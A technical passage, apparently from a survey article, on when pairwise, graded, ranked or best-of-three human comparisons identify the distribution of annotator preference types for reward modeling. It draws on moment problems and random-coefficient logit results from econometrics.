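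When the margin τ is 1/√5 (about 0.447), the data contain no information about the third moment. No such margin exists for M_1 or M_2 in any dimension, so a developer who only wants the average and the spread can use any τ.

With τ = 0.5, yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish some populations on the circle. Suppose three equal camps have types at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The types that answer yes to a question fill an arc of exactly 120 degrees. Every such arc contains one camp (unless camps sit exactly on its ends), so one third of people answer yes to every question. Turning all three camps by 60 degrees changes the third moment but not the share of yes answers. Ordinary comparisons distinguish these two populations, because a half-circle contains one camp or two, depending on where it lies.

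Each moment has finitely many blind spots, so the set of all blind spots is countable, and a margin picked at random has probability zero of being in it. Mathematicians have studied the same set in connection with Peter Ungar's 1954 "freak theorem", which concerns functions that average to zero over every cap of a given size. *Uniform distribution on the sphere and caps* (Volčič, 2010) shows that on the circle the exceptional caps are the arcs that cover a rational fraction of it. In higher dimensions the blind spots are dense, so every margin lies arbitrarily close to a blind spot of some high moment. A margin close to a moment's blind spot still identifies that moment, but estimating it requires dividing by a tiny number, which magnifies the sampling error.

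Some margins are safe in this respect too. Bilyk, Mastrianni and Steinerberger (2023), in *Single radius spherical cap discrepancy via gegenbadly approximable numbers*, prove a bound which implies that in three dimensions the factors at τ = 1/2 and τ = 1/√2 are never zero. As the degree rises, these factors shrink only as fast as the odd factors of an ordinary comparison. Which margins are safe depends on the dimension, since 1/2 is a blind spot on the circle. In dimensions 2, 6, 10 and so on, no margin meets their bound.

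A developer can also design the questions to avoid blind spots. Many interfaces let annotators choose between "slightly better" and "much better", which records the ordinary answer along with the graded one. The ordinary answer supplies all the odd moments, so only blind spots of even moments still matter. Varying the length of q also helps, because a pair of length r with margin τ works like a pair of length one with margin τ/r, and no moment is blind over a whole range of margins.

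In high dimensions, the size of the margin τ matters more than blind spots. The factor for M_1 is c_d(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2). With d = 100, the power of 1 − τ² is about 0.6 at τ = 0.1 but less than one in a million at τ = 0.5, because hardly any random direction lies that close to a person's type.

### Answers with random errors

The results for ordinary comparisons also hold for annotators who say yes with probability ψ(θ·q), provided their errors are independent across answers. The proof for k comparisons is the same, with c_d replaced by a smaller factor c_d(ψ). This factor appears k times, so errors weaken the signal more than they do with single answers. In the earlier three-dimensional example, logistic errors cut the factor to about a third of its value, which cuts the signal for M_2 to about a tenth. In the two-population example, the share of double yeses becomes 30 percent in A and 25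 percent in B, compared with 50 and 0 percent without errors.

Ge and colleagues also state that two noisy comparisons identify the whole distribution. That requires a condition they don't spell out, namely that ψ has a nonzero factor for every odd degree. Suppose ψ were a straight line, ψ(t) = 1/2 + t/4. The probability of a double yes would then be

1/4 + (M_1·q + M_1·q′)/8 + qᵀM_2q′/16,

which contains the first two moments and nothing else. The logistic curve does meet the condition, since none of its odd factors is zero. But for comparisons of length one it is so nearly straight that the factor for degree 3 drops from 0.0625 to about 0.001 in three dimensions. Pairs of outputs that differ more would help, because a longer q reaches the curved part of ψ.

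### Design choices and claims about people

The developer controls some of the conditions behind these theorems. Others have to be true of the annotators.

| Assumption | Where it matters | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can ask about every direction | all three theorems | mostly the outputs available |
| The data show which answers belong together | k comparisons and two comparisons | record-keeping |
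| One type lies behind all of a person's answers, and errors are independent | k comparisons and two comparisons | people |
| Everyone shares the same known ψ | noisy answers | people |
| Everyone applies the same margin | graded comparisons | people |

Linking answers is the easiest condition to meet, since it requires only a record that stores a person's two answers together, without names. Different people don't have to answer the same question. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the judgments of different pools of annotators, leaves out PRISM because no two participants there rate the same item. This doesn't rule out PRISM for the two-comparison theorem, which needs only several answers per person. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' annotators completed a median of 26 conversations each, so an analyst can pair answers from different conversations. A passing mood or a misread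 prompt is then less likely to affect both answers.

The range of directions is harder to obtain. The two-comparison proof uses every pair of directions, and the graded proof also needs outputs that lie a fixed distance apart in the embedding. Ge and colleagues list learning from a restricted set of questions as an open problem. Prompting a model for diverse answers widens the range. But the two directions will usually come from different prompts, so the assumption also requires the same θ to govern a person's choices about, say, medical advice and a poem.

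Behavioral research gives reason to doubt that all of a person's answers come from one stable type. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot or answer without having any. Converse found in 1964 that survey respondents asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably elicit stable preferences, and think the problem is mainly with questions about values. They analyzed PRISM and PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, and found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of that lean may come from the rating format, since a habit of rating everything high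 would cancel out in a comparison of two outputs.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent where they had first said "much better" and 59 percent where they had said "slightly better". If all reversals came from independent errors that were equally likely in every judgment, people would pick their usual favorite about 80 percent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The figures are rough with only ten people, and a retest alone can't distinguish random errors from a real change of mind.

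If each person's type shifts at random between answers around a personal average m, two linked comparisons give the average of m ⊗ m, which reflects only lasting differences between people. A single graded comparison measures the person's type at that moment, so its M_2 also includes the temporary shifts. The two methods agree only if types are stable, so a developer could check stability by collecting both kinds of data.

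The k-comparison formula does not require ψ to be known. The diagonal entries of M_2 add up to 1, so those of the uncorrected average, E[Q_2 q₁ ⊗ q₂], add up to c_d(ψ)², and the analyst can measure c_d(ψ) from two linked answers. This works only if types are stable and everyone has the same ψ. If some annotators are more careful and their answers carry twice the signal, they count twice as much as others in the estimate of M_1 and four times as much in the estimate of M_2.

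Errors may also vary with the question, since a confusing prompt makes everyone less consistent. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that yes-or-no answers determine only the utility gap divided by the scale of the noise, so doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. They prove that known margins can separate the gap from the scale unless the margins can be explained by giving each response a fixed bonus. Suppose response a is compared with b, b with c, and a with c. Margins of 1, 1 and 2 fit bonuses of 2, 1 and 0 and so don't determine the scale, while margins of 1, 1 and 1 fit no set of bonuses and do determine it. The proof takes the model's scores for each comparison as given, but real strength labels don't supply those scores. Most prompts in their training data also have only one pair of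 responses.

One advantage of graded comparisons is that people find it easier to say "much better" than to put a number on their utility. The theorem holds even if the developer doesn't know the threshold τ that annotators have in mind, as long as they all use the same one. In three dimensions, the share of yes answers averaged over all directions is (1 − τ)/2 for any population, so the developer can calculate τ from it.

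Whether people share a margin is less certain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) learns preference strength from signals such as response times. It compares these signals only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because a quick answer may mean something different from a slow person than from a fast one. With one graded answer per person, an analyst can't make that correction. Khorasani and colleagues found that the strength labels in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, predict whether annotators agree but don't mark equal steps in utility. The assumption of a shared margin also fails if people report strength in absolute terms, because someone who cares little about any of the attributes might never say "much better", even when an output matches their type perfectly.

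Unequal margins can distort the estimate, as an example in three dimensions shows. Suppose half the population consists of two opposed camps on the first axis and the other half of two opposed camps on the second, so that the diagonal of M_2 is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first half says "much better" above a margin of 0.3 and the second half only above 0.7. An analyst who assumes a single margin would calculate τ = 0.5 from the overall share of yes answers and estimate the diagonal as (0.42, 0.53, 0.05). The two axes that divide people are still clear in this estimate, but the second division wrongly appears larger than the first, and a slight disagreement appears on the third axis, where there is none.

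## When moments determine the distribution, and what a few of them tell

The theorems about two comparisons and about graded comparisons first recover the moments, then use them to recover the type distribution. The second step depends on whether two different distributions can have the same moments of every order, which is known as the moment problem. On the sphere they can't, so the full sequence of moments determines how preferences are distributed. For quantities with no upper limit, such as willingness to pay, different distributions sometimes have all the same moments.

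### Why the moments suffice on the sphere

Felix Hausdorff solved the problem for a bounded interval in the early 1920s. Suppose a quantity X lies between 0 and 1 for every person. For large n, the share of people with X at most x is approximately

Σ_{j ≤ nx} (n choose j) E[X^j (1 − X)^(n−j)],

and multiplying out the brackets leaves only moments of X. To see why this works, imagine that each person tosses a coin n times and that X is their chance of heads. The jth term is the share of people who get exactly j heads. With many tosses, everyone's proportion of heads is close to their own X, so counting people by heads sorts them by X.

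For types on the sphere, Ge and colleagues outline the standard proof. The moments are the population averages of products of the coordinates of θ, so they determine the average of any polynomial in those coordinates. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, for any continuous function f on the sphere and any tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of f at every type, so their averages differ by at most that tolerance. Two populations with the same moments therefore have the same average of every continuous function.

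Those averages determine the distribution, by the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem. An analyst can find the share of annotators in some region of the sphere, for instance, by averaging a function that equals 1 inside the region and slopes down to 0 just outside it, then making the slope steeper and steeper.

The proof relies on the sphere being bounded. On the whole line, every nonconstant polynomial is unbounded, so it can't stay close to a bounded function everywhere.

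### When two distributions share every moment

Economists usually let a person's weights have any length. Write β for such a vector and m_l for the average of ‖β‖^l. Carleman's condition is

Σ_{l ≥ 1} m_l^(−1/l) = ∞.

If the sum is infinite, no other distribution has the same moments. The condition limits how fast the moments grow, and therefore how much of the population can lie far in the tails. If every β has length at most B, every term is at least 1/B and the sum is infinite, even if the analyst doesn't know B. For a normal distribution the terms shrink like 1/√l, so the sum is still infinite. For exponential tails they shrink like 1/l, which is just slow enough for the sum to be infinite.

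The lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, fails the condition. In its standard form m_l = e^(l²/2), so the terms are e^(−l/2) and add up to about 1.54. A failure doesn't prove that another distribution with the same moments exists, but Heyde showed in 1963 that the lognormal has many. If f is its density, then for any number a between −1 and 1 the density

f_a(x) = f(x) (1 + a sin(2π ln x))

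has exactly the same moments. To check this, write x = e^Z with Z standard normal. The sine changes the kth moment by a·E[e^(kZ) sin(2πZ)]. Multiplying a normal density by e^(kZ) shifts it by k and rescales it, which gives a·e^(k²/2) E[sin(2π(Z + k))]. Because k is a whole number, the shift doesn't affect the sine, and the sine of a symmetric variable averages to zero.

The distributions are clearly different. Half of the lognormal population has a value below 1, compared with 43.5 percent of the population with a = 1.

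Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models*, sort other common distributions in this way:

| Distribution | Are all moments finite? | Do the moments determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | yes |
| Gamma, Laplace, logistic | yes | yes |
| Cube of a normal variable | yes | no |
| Lognormal | yes | no |
| Student's t, Pareto | no | no |

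The normal variable and its cube contain the same information about each person, because cubing is reversible. Whether moments determine a distribution can therefore depend on the scale the analyst uses.

### Reading moments from how choices respond

Carleman's condition matters in econometrics because several proofs recover the moments of β from small changes in the options people choose between. The best-known proof concerns the random coefficients logit model, in which each consumer has their own β and picks one of several products, or none, with errors of the kind that produce Bradley–Terry probabilities. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that choices determine the distribution of β, without assuming it is normal or belongs to another named family. The product attributes only have to vary within a small region.

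An earlier version of that work, Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, gives the steps. Let x be the attributes of one product, hold the other products at zero, and write the share of people who choose it as P(x) = E[g(x·β)], where g is a known smooth function. Differentiating l times at x = 0 gives

∂^l P / ∂x_{i₁}⋯∂x_{i_l} = g^(l)(0) · E[β_{i₁}⋯β_{i_l}].

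The slope of the share gives the average of β, as it did for logistic answers to small comparisons. The curvature gives the second moments, and higher derivatives give higher moments. The method works for every order l at which g^(l)(0) isn't zero.

With only two options, g is the logistic curve, whose even derivatives are zero at that point. The analyst then recovers only the odd moments, which agrees with the result for single comparisons on the sphere. With three or more options, none of the derivatives is zero. Bajari and colleagues prove this by writing each derivative as a polynomial in J, the number of products other than the outside option, and showing that its only possible positive integer root is J = 1.

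The difference arises because two equal options each start with a 50 percent share, which one person's liking can raise as much as another's dislike can lower it. With three equal options, each share starts at 33 percent and has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose an output has utility 1 for half the annotators and −1 for the other half. Against one neutral alternative, it wins 50 percent of choices, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Against two neutral alternatives, it wins 36.6 percent, compared with 33.3 percent under indifference. One choice from three outputs can therefore reveal opposed preferences that one choice from two can't.

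This method requires the analyst to know g, and so to know how errors are distributed. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, replace that knowledge with the assumption that people choose what they like best. Let V be the average utility of people's best option, as a function of the utilities that the attributes contribute to each product. Average demand for a product is the derivative of V with respect to that product's utility. For two products with one attribute each, differentiating demand twice more at zero gives

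∂²Y₂/∂x₁² = V₁₁₂ E[β₁²] and ∂²Y₁/∂x₁∂x₂ = V₁₁₂ E[β₁β₂],

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the average demands. The unknown number V₁₁₂ is the same in both equations because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Dividing one by the other removes it and leaves the ratio E[β₁β₂]/E[β₁²]. A second pair of equations gives E[β₂²]/E[β₁β₂]. The analyst thus learns all the second moments up to a common scale, and the same approach works for higher orders.

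The argument fails when V₁₁₂ is zero, for example because demand for one product doesn't respond to the other. It also requires errors to be independent of β, which they aren't if annotators who care most about accuracy also answer most carefully.

Both proofs identify the moments with no condition on the tails except that the moments are finite. To get from the moments to the distribution, Bajari and colleagues assume Carleman's condition, while Allen and Rehbeck directly assume that the moments determine the distribution.

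### Limited questions need thinner tails

The earlier argument about willingness to pay didn't need such an assumption, because the analyst observed the share of buyers at every price. Here, the analyst sees only what happens near zero and has to extrapolate. Gaillac and Gautier describe a trade-off between how widely the attributes vary and how much one must assume about tastes. An assumption in Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022), *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, reflects the same trade-off. Either the attributes vary without limit and tastes may have any distribution, or the attributes vary within a small region and the distribution of tastes must have thin tails. Bounded tastes satisfy the thin-tail condition but aren't necessary for it.

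Suppose the lognormal and its twin with a = 1 describe what people in two populations would pay for a feature, and people answer without error. At a price of 1, 50 percent of the first population and 56.5 percent of the second would buy, so a single well-chosen price is enough to distinguish them.

Now suppose the values are weights β on one attribute and annotators make logistic errors. An output with x more of the attribute wins a share E[σ(xβ)] of comparisons. All derivatives of this share at x = 0 are the same in the two populations. The shares differ away from x = 0, but always by less than 0.02 percentage points, so an analyst would need tens of millions of answers to detect the difference.

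When moments don't determine a distribution, choices may still identify it in principle. Wang (2020) proves identification in a related model of market demand without restricting the moments of tastes, assuming the analyst knows the demand functions. Such identification can still be of little practical use. Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, shows that the logit model identifies the quantiles of β only irregularly, which rules out the usual rate of convergence.

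Types on the sphere have no tails, but a limited range of questions causes a similar problem. Gaillac and Gautier prove that error-free single comparisons from a small patch of directions can identify the type distribution under two conditions. First, the population must not contain both a type and its exact opposite, which is weaker than requiring all types to lie in one half of the sphere. Second, the odd part of the density must be extremely smooth, with harmonics that shrink quickly as their degree rises. A function that smooth can't be zero on a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. The population must therefore include one type from almost every pair of opposites, so the theorem doesn't cover a population of a few separate clusters.

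### Is it fair to assume thin tails?

Ge and colleagues don't need a separate assumption that types are bounded, because they have already rescaled every type to length one. Other ways of fixing the scale can create heavy tails in the same population. Suppose types are spread evenly over the half of a circle on which the weight on price savings is positive. All their moments exist and determine the distribution. But willingness to pay, the ratio of the other weight to the weight on price savings, has a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The extreme values come from people who barely care about money.

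If the analyst fixes the size of the errors instead, the length of β measures how strong a person's preferences are relative to those errors. A bound on that length then restricts choices only weakly. Someone whose β has length 10 errs about once in 22,000 answers when the comparison has length one and points along β. No realistic dataset could distinguish this person from someone whose β has length 1,000.

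The bound matters a great deal for average utility. If one person in a thousand has a β of length 1,000, that group can shift the average of β by one unit. In theory, the slope of the choice shares at zero includes these people in full, but an analyst who measures it from ordinary pairs of outputs will miss most of their influence. This is because their answers change gradually only for comparisons of length around 1/1,000 and look certain at any larger difference. Assuming thin tails is therefore reasonable for predicting choices but risky for comparing how much is at stake for different people.

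An analyst can find the average and the variance without Carleman's condition, because each derivative gives its own moment, provided that moment is finite. Bajari and colleagues point out that if only the first 100 derivatives of g are nonzero, the method still yields the first 100 moments.

Assuming a parametric family can also make a few moments enough to determine the distribution. Two moments determine a normal distribution, and Allen and Rehbeck note that the parameters of a lognormal may be identified too, if the analyst knows that the distribution is lognormal. If a lognormal has mean m and variance v, its logarithm has variance ln(1 + v/m²). But matching the moments doesn't show that the family is right. An analyst who fitted a lognormal to the moments of the twin population would match them perfectly but put half the population below 1, when the true figure is 43.5 percent. Gaillac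 and Gautier object more generally that economic theory rarely motivates such families and that they can seriously affect the results.

### No finite number of moments is enough

Even on the sphere, the theorem requires infinitely many moments. Ge and colleagues show that for any k, two populations can share their first k moments and differ in the next. They start from types spread evenly over the sphere and add a small ripple of degree k + 1,

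h(θ) = Re((θ₁ + iθ₂)^(k+1)),

where Re means the real part. On a circle this is cos((k + 1)α), a wave with k + 1 peaks. For a small ε > 0, one population has density 1 + εh relative to the even spread and the other has 1 − εh, so the peaks of one are the troughs of the other.

The function h is a spherical harmonic of degree k + 1, so its product with any polynomial of lower degree averages to zero over the sphere. The ripple therefore does not change the first k moments. The moments of order k + 1 do differ, because h is itself a polynomial of that degree and its average is positive in the first population and negative in the second.

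The three equal camps from the example of graded comparisons, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on the circle, keep the same first and second moments after rotating them all by 60 degrees. A population spread evenly around the circle also has these moments. All three populations have an average type of zero and the same variance in every direction, so an analyst with only M_1 and M_2 can't tell whether there are any camps.

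Still, sharing many moments does force two distributions to be close. Ge and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If two distributions on the sphere share their first k moments, then

W₁ ≤ C·d/k,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on d, k or the distributions.

The proof uses the fact that the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference between the two populations in the average of f, over all functions f on the sphere whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A polynomial of degree k has the same average in both populations, so the averages of f can differ by at most twice the largest gap between f and the polynomial. A 1964 theorem of Newman and Shapiro guarantees a polynomial for which that gap is at most a constant times d/k.

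On the circle, no rate better than 1/k is possible. A population split into k + 1 equal, evenly spaced camps has the same first k moments as one spread evenly around the circle, but turning the even spread into the camps means moving everyone to the nearest camp, an average of 90/(k + 1) degrees. The bound is less informative in high dimensions, because two points on the sphere are never more than 2 apart and the inequality therefore gives no information until k exceeds Cd/2.

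### What different decisions need

A decision based on average utility needs only the first moment, and one based on risk-adjusted welfare needs only the first two. The first two moments also limit how large a dissatisfied minority can be. By Cantelli's inequality, if utility has mean m and variance v, the share of people at or below m − t is at most v/(v + t²). In the concision and warmth example, the output (1, 1) has mean 1.1 and variance 0.27. With t = 0.9, at most 0.27/(0.27 + 0.81) = 25 percent of annotators can have a utility of 0.2 or less, which is exactly the share that dislikes warmth.

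Risk-adjusted welfare is sensitive to errors in the moments. Ge and colleagues show that if the estimates of M_1 and M_2 are off by at most ε, and no output is longer than B, the score can be off by as much as √3(α + 1)B√ε, where α is the number of standard deviations subtracted from the average. The error grows with √ε because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For example, an output on which everyone agrees has zero variance, but a variance error of 0.01 gives it an apparent standard deviation of 0.1. Penalizing the variance instead avoids the square root, since the error in the variance is at most 3εB².

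A penalty on the standard deviation can also lower an output's score when some people gain and nobody loses. Suppose 90 percent of annotators have type (1, 0) and 10 percent have type (0, 1). Compared with a neutral output (0, 0), the output (0, 1) makes the second group better off and leaves the first group unaffected. But it has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, so with α = 1 it scores −0.2, below the neutral output's score of 0.

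Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, never does this, because the logarithm always rises with utility. It still favors equality, since the logarithm falls steeply near zero. Its ranking also doesn't depend on the length of people's types, because multiplying all of a person's weights by a constant adds the same amount to their log utility for every output.

The drawback is that every utility must be positive. If a population contains two opposite types, any output gives at least one of them a utility of zero or less. A developer can add a constant to all utilities, but the choice of constant can change the ranking.

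No finite number of moments gives Nash welfare exactly, because the logarithm isn't a polynomial. Ge and colleagues approximate it with one. If all utilities lie between a and b, the error with k moments is at most

(√r − 1)/(k + 1) · (1 − 2/(√r + 1))^k, with r = b/a.

(The paper prints r = a/b, which would make the bound negative for even k; the proof needs b/a.) For utilities between 0.1 and 0.9, r is 9 and the bound is 0.5 with one moment, 0.17 with two, 0.063 with three and 0.025 with four. The approximation with two moments is

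log u ≈ 5.625u − 3.125u² − 2.70,

so the estimate is a weighted average utility minus a penalty on the mean square. This parabola rises all the way up to u = 0.9, so unlike the standard deviation penalty it never counts a gain as a loss within the range.

Because errors in a logarithm correspond to percentages, the method can misrank two outputs whose geometric mean utilities differ by up to 40 percent with two moments, and by up to about 5 percent with four. In the concision and warmth example, the output (1, 1) gives utilities of 1.4 and 0.2, with a geometric mean of 0.86, and the neutral-toned output (1.3, 0) gives everyone 1.04. Here r is 7, and the bound guarantees the right ranking with three moments but not with two.

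Choosing a set of outputs is harder. A developer might offer several responses and let each annotator take their favorite, so that the value of a set W is E[max_{φ∈W} θ·φ]. If the three camps are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, three outputs of length one that point at them give everyone a utility of 1. If the camps are at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, the same outputs give everyone 0.5. The two populations have the same first two moments, so the developer can't tell from those moments which set to offer.

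The Wasserstein bound gives a number of moments that is always enough. An annotator's utility from their favorite changes by at most B per unit of distance between types, so the value of a set differs by at most CBd/k between two populations that share k moments. Ge and colleagues' procedure constructs any distribution that has the known moments and picks the best set for it. The result is at most 2CBd/k worse than the best set for the true population. A loss of at most ε therefore requires

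k = 2CBd/ε.

The published formula is 2Bd/ε because the last step of the proof drops the constant C. For B = 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, it gives 200 moments, up to that constant. In ten dimensions, M_200 alone has about 1.8 × 10^15 distinct entries, so the theorem shows what information the moments contain but doesn't give a practical method.

Small sets need far fewer moments than this. For two outputs with utilities u₁ and u₂, the larger utility is

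max(u₁, u₂) = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + |u₁ − u₂|/2.

M_1 gives the average of the first part. The second part depends on a type only through the number θ·q, where q is the difference between the outputs, so the dimension d doesn't matter. The best polynomial of degree six is within 0.046 of |t| for t between −1 and 1. For outputs of length at most one, this keeps the error in the value of a pair below 0.05 and the loss from picking the wrong pair below 0.1. Similarly, the choice from a set of ℓ outputs depends only on the part of θ in their span, so ℓ + 1 can replace d in the general bound.

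The polynomial for a pair of outputs uses M_2, M_4 and M_6, and in ten dimensions M_6 has 5,005 distinct entries. Because these moments have even order, choosing as few as two outputs well generally requires more than one ordinary comparison per person.

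## Identification from rankings, response times and other answers

Two linked comparisons or one graded comparison per person can reveal the even moments that one ordinary comparison leaves out. The proofs of this assume linear utilities and types of length one. Other researchers use different models of preference. They time people's answers, restrict the questions to a fixed list of items, or ask people to pick the best of three outputs.

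### Correlated utilities and the best of three

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) treats an annotator's utilities for a list of n outputs, X₁, …, X_n, as one draw from a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It doesn't use an embedding. The annotator picks the output with the highest utility. Economists call this the correlated probit model. A positive covariance between two outputs means that people who like one of them more than average tend to like the other more than average too.

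Choices don't determine the zero point or the scale of utility, so the model constrains each person's utilities to sum to zero and sets the average variance to one.

Even then, pairwise comparisons don't determine μ and Σ. The share of people who prefer output i to output j is

P(X_i ≥ X_j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s_ij is the standard deviation of the utility gap X_i − X_j. Each pair gives one equation and brings in one unknown spread s_ij. The means add n − 1 unknowns, and fixing the scale removes one, so there are n − 2 more unknowns than equations. With three or more outputs, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ fit any set of pairwise shares that the model can produce. If all the means are zero, for example, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the covariance.

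Offering three outputs at once reveals the missing information. Suppose the three means are equal, and draw a triangle whose corners are the outputs and whose sides have lengths s₁₂, s₁₃ and s₂₃. Output 1 wins when both X₁ − X₂ and X₁ − X₃ are positive. The correlation between these two gaps is the cosine of the triangle's angle at corner 1, and the standard formula for two normal variables gives

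P(output 1 is best) = 1/2 − (angle at corner 1)/360°.

If 45 percent of people choose output 1, 45 percent choose output 2 and 10 percent choose output 3, the angles are 18, 18 and 144 degrees. The side between outputs 1 and 2 is 1.9 times as long as either of the others. Output 3 is a compromise that few people like best, while outputs 1 and 2 appeal to opposite tastes. Pairwise comparisons would show a 50/50 split for each of the three pairs.

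The general proof allows unequal means. Because each person's three utilities sum to zero, they correspond to a point in a plane. The lines X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and X₁ = X₃ cut this plane into six slices, one for each ranking, and the population forms an oval cloud. Stretching the plane makes the cloud round but changes the angles between the lines. Each pairwise share then gives the distance from the center of the cloud to one line. Given the distances to two lines, the share of people in a wedge between them determines the angle at which they cross. The three utility gaps satisfy X₁ − X₃ = (X₁ − X₂) + (X₂ − X₃), which determines how much the plane was stretched in each direction. Undoing the stretch gives μ and Σ for the three outputs, up to scale.

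With more than three outputs, the analyst solves each group of three separately and then puts the groups on a common scale. If two groups share a pair of outputs, the spread of that pair's utility gap must be the same in both.

The proof uses the shares of full rankings, which come from the identity

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is best of the three).

An analyst who collects only best-of-three choices therefore needs pairwise shares as well. With three outputs, the best-of-three shares provide only two free numbers, but there are four unknowns when the means can differ. Rankings provide five free numbers.

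For finite samples, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that every ranking of any three outputs has probability at least γ. If each observation is a ranking of three outputs chosen by the analyst, the number that suffices to estimate every entry of μ and Σ within ε is of order

n² / (ε² γ²⁴),

up to logarithmic factors. Six rankings share the total probability, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor γ^(−24) is at least 4.7 × 10^18. Halving γ multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. The bound shows how the requirement grows with n and ε but is far too large to plan a study with.

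A lower bound of order n²/ε² shows that the dependence on n and ε is nearly the best possible. If some pair of outputs appears together in fewer than about log(1/δ)/(4ε²) rankings, there are two covariance matrices that the data can't reliably distinguish. For 1,000 outputs and ε = δ = 0.05, each pair must appear about 300 times. A ranking of three outputs covers three pairs, so the total is about 50 million rankings. Language models constantly produce new outputs, so a developer can't estimate a separate covariance for every pair. The linear model avoids this problem by describing all outputs with the same d attributes.

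### One choice from three in the linear model

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, keep linear utilities but let each person's weight vector β have any length, and they assume answers have logistic errors. They use the familiar example of opposed camps to show that one binary answer per person doesn't identify the distribution of β. Such answers can still identify the average β when utility gaps vary around zero.

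If each person instead picks a favorite from three outputs, the whole distribution is identified, even without a full ranking. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from Fox and colleagues' 2012 theorem on the random coefficients logit model. The theorem requires at least three options, attributes that vary around zero, moments that satisfy Carleman's condition, and independence between β and the attributes people see. A developer can meet the last condition by assigning prompts and responses at random. It may fail when people write their own prompts, because what they ask about can depend on what they value.

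Three-way preferences are necessary, as the paper's subtitle claims, only if the alternative is one ordinary comparison per person. Two linked comparisons also work in Ge and colleagues' model. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves show that many binary answers from one person can identify that person's β. Under logistic errors, the log-odds of a choice equal β·q, so d comparisons in independent directions give d linear equations. But this argument assumes the person's choice probabilities are known. One binary answer to each question doesn't reveal a probability, so the analyst would have to repeat questions or ask many more.

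The paper's practical algorithm, EM-DPO, replaces the continuous distribution with a fixed number of types. It first estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. It then trains one language model per type, giving more weight to the answers of annotators who probably belong to that type, and repeats both steps. The identification theorem doesn't guarantee that this procedure finds the right types, since the procedure's result can depend on its starting values.

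### Ideal points and a fixed list of questions

People don't always prefer more of an attribute. They may want a response of moderate length, for instance, rather than a shorter or longer one. In an ideal-point model, each person has a favorite point u in the space of attributes and prefers whichever output is closer to it. A comparison of outputs a and b then shows which side of a boundary u lies on. The boundary runs through the midpoint between a and b, at right angles to the line joining them.

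Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what an analyst with a fixed list of pairs can learn from one error-free answer per person. The pairs' boundaries divide the space of ideal points into regions, and the goal is to find the share of people in each region. The answers can't give finer detail than this, because none shows where in a region a person's ideal point lies.

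When ideal points lie on a line, comparisons identify the share of people in each interval between midpoints. Each comparison gives the cumulative distribution at the midpoint of its two options, and subtraction gives the share in each interval. For example, if 30 percent of people have an ideal length below 100 words and 80 percent have one below 300 words, then 50 percent have one in between. For a fixed list of midpoints, the error in these shares falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of people who answer each comparison.

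In two or more dimensions, the shares are generally not identified. Suppose one question separates people who want short responses from those who want long ones, and another separates formal from casual tastes. In one population, half want short, formal responses and half want long, casual ones. In another, half want short, casual responses and half want long, formal ones. Each question splits both populations 50/50.

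In d dimensions, m boundaries can create on the order of m^d regions, but the answers provide only m independent shares, plus the constraint that the regions' shares add up to 100 percent. The result requires boundaries that cross. If they are all parallel, there are only m + 1 regions and the problem is the same as on a line.

Knowing that people form only a few groups isn't enough either, since each population in the example has only two groups. Tatli and colleagues give a geometric condition under which the answers still determine the regions. When two boundaries cross, everyone must give the same answer to at least one question. For example, if everyone wants a short response, the answers about formality determine the regions.

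Without such a condition, the answers still limit each region's share. If 80 percent want short responses and 70 percent want formal ones, between 50 and 70 percent want both. To get a single estimate from among the populations that the answers can't distinguish, Tatli and colleagues add a penalty that favors similar densities in neighboring regions. One part of their error bound shrinks as more people answer, but the other depends on how far the true distribution is from an even spread and doesn't shrink.

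This failure comes from the fixed list of outputs, not from the limit of one answer per person. If the analyst could place outputs anywhere, the boundaries could have any position and direction. Single answers would then give the share of people on each side of every boundary, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem these shares determine the whole distribution of ideal points.

This doesn't contradict the result about opposed camps, as we can see by writing the model in linear form. Up to a constant for each person, utility is

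−‖x − u‖² = 2u·x − ‖x‖² + constant.

This is a linear utility with one extra attribute, −‖x‖², to which everyone gives the same positive weight. The population therefore meets Ichimura and Thompson's condition, with the extra attribute in the role of price.

### How quickly people answer

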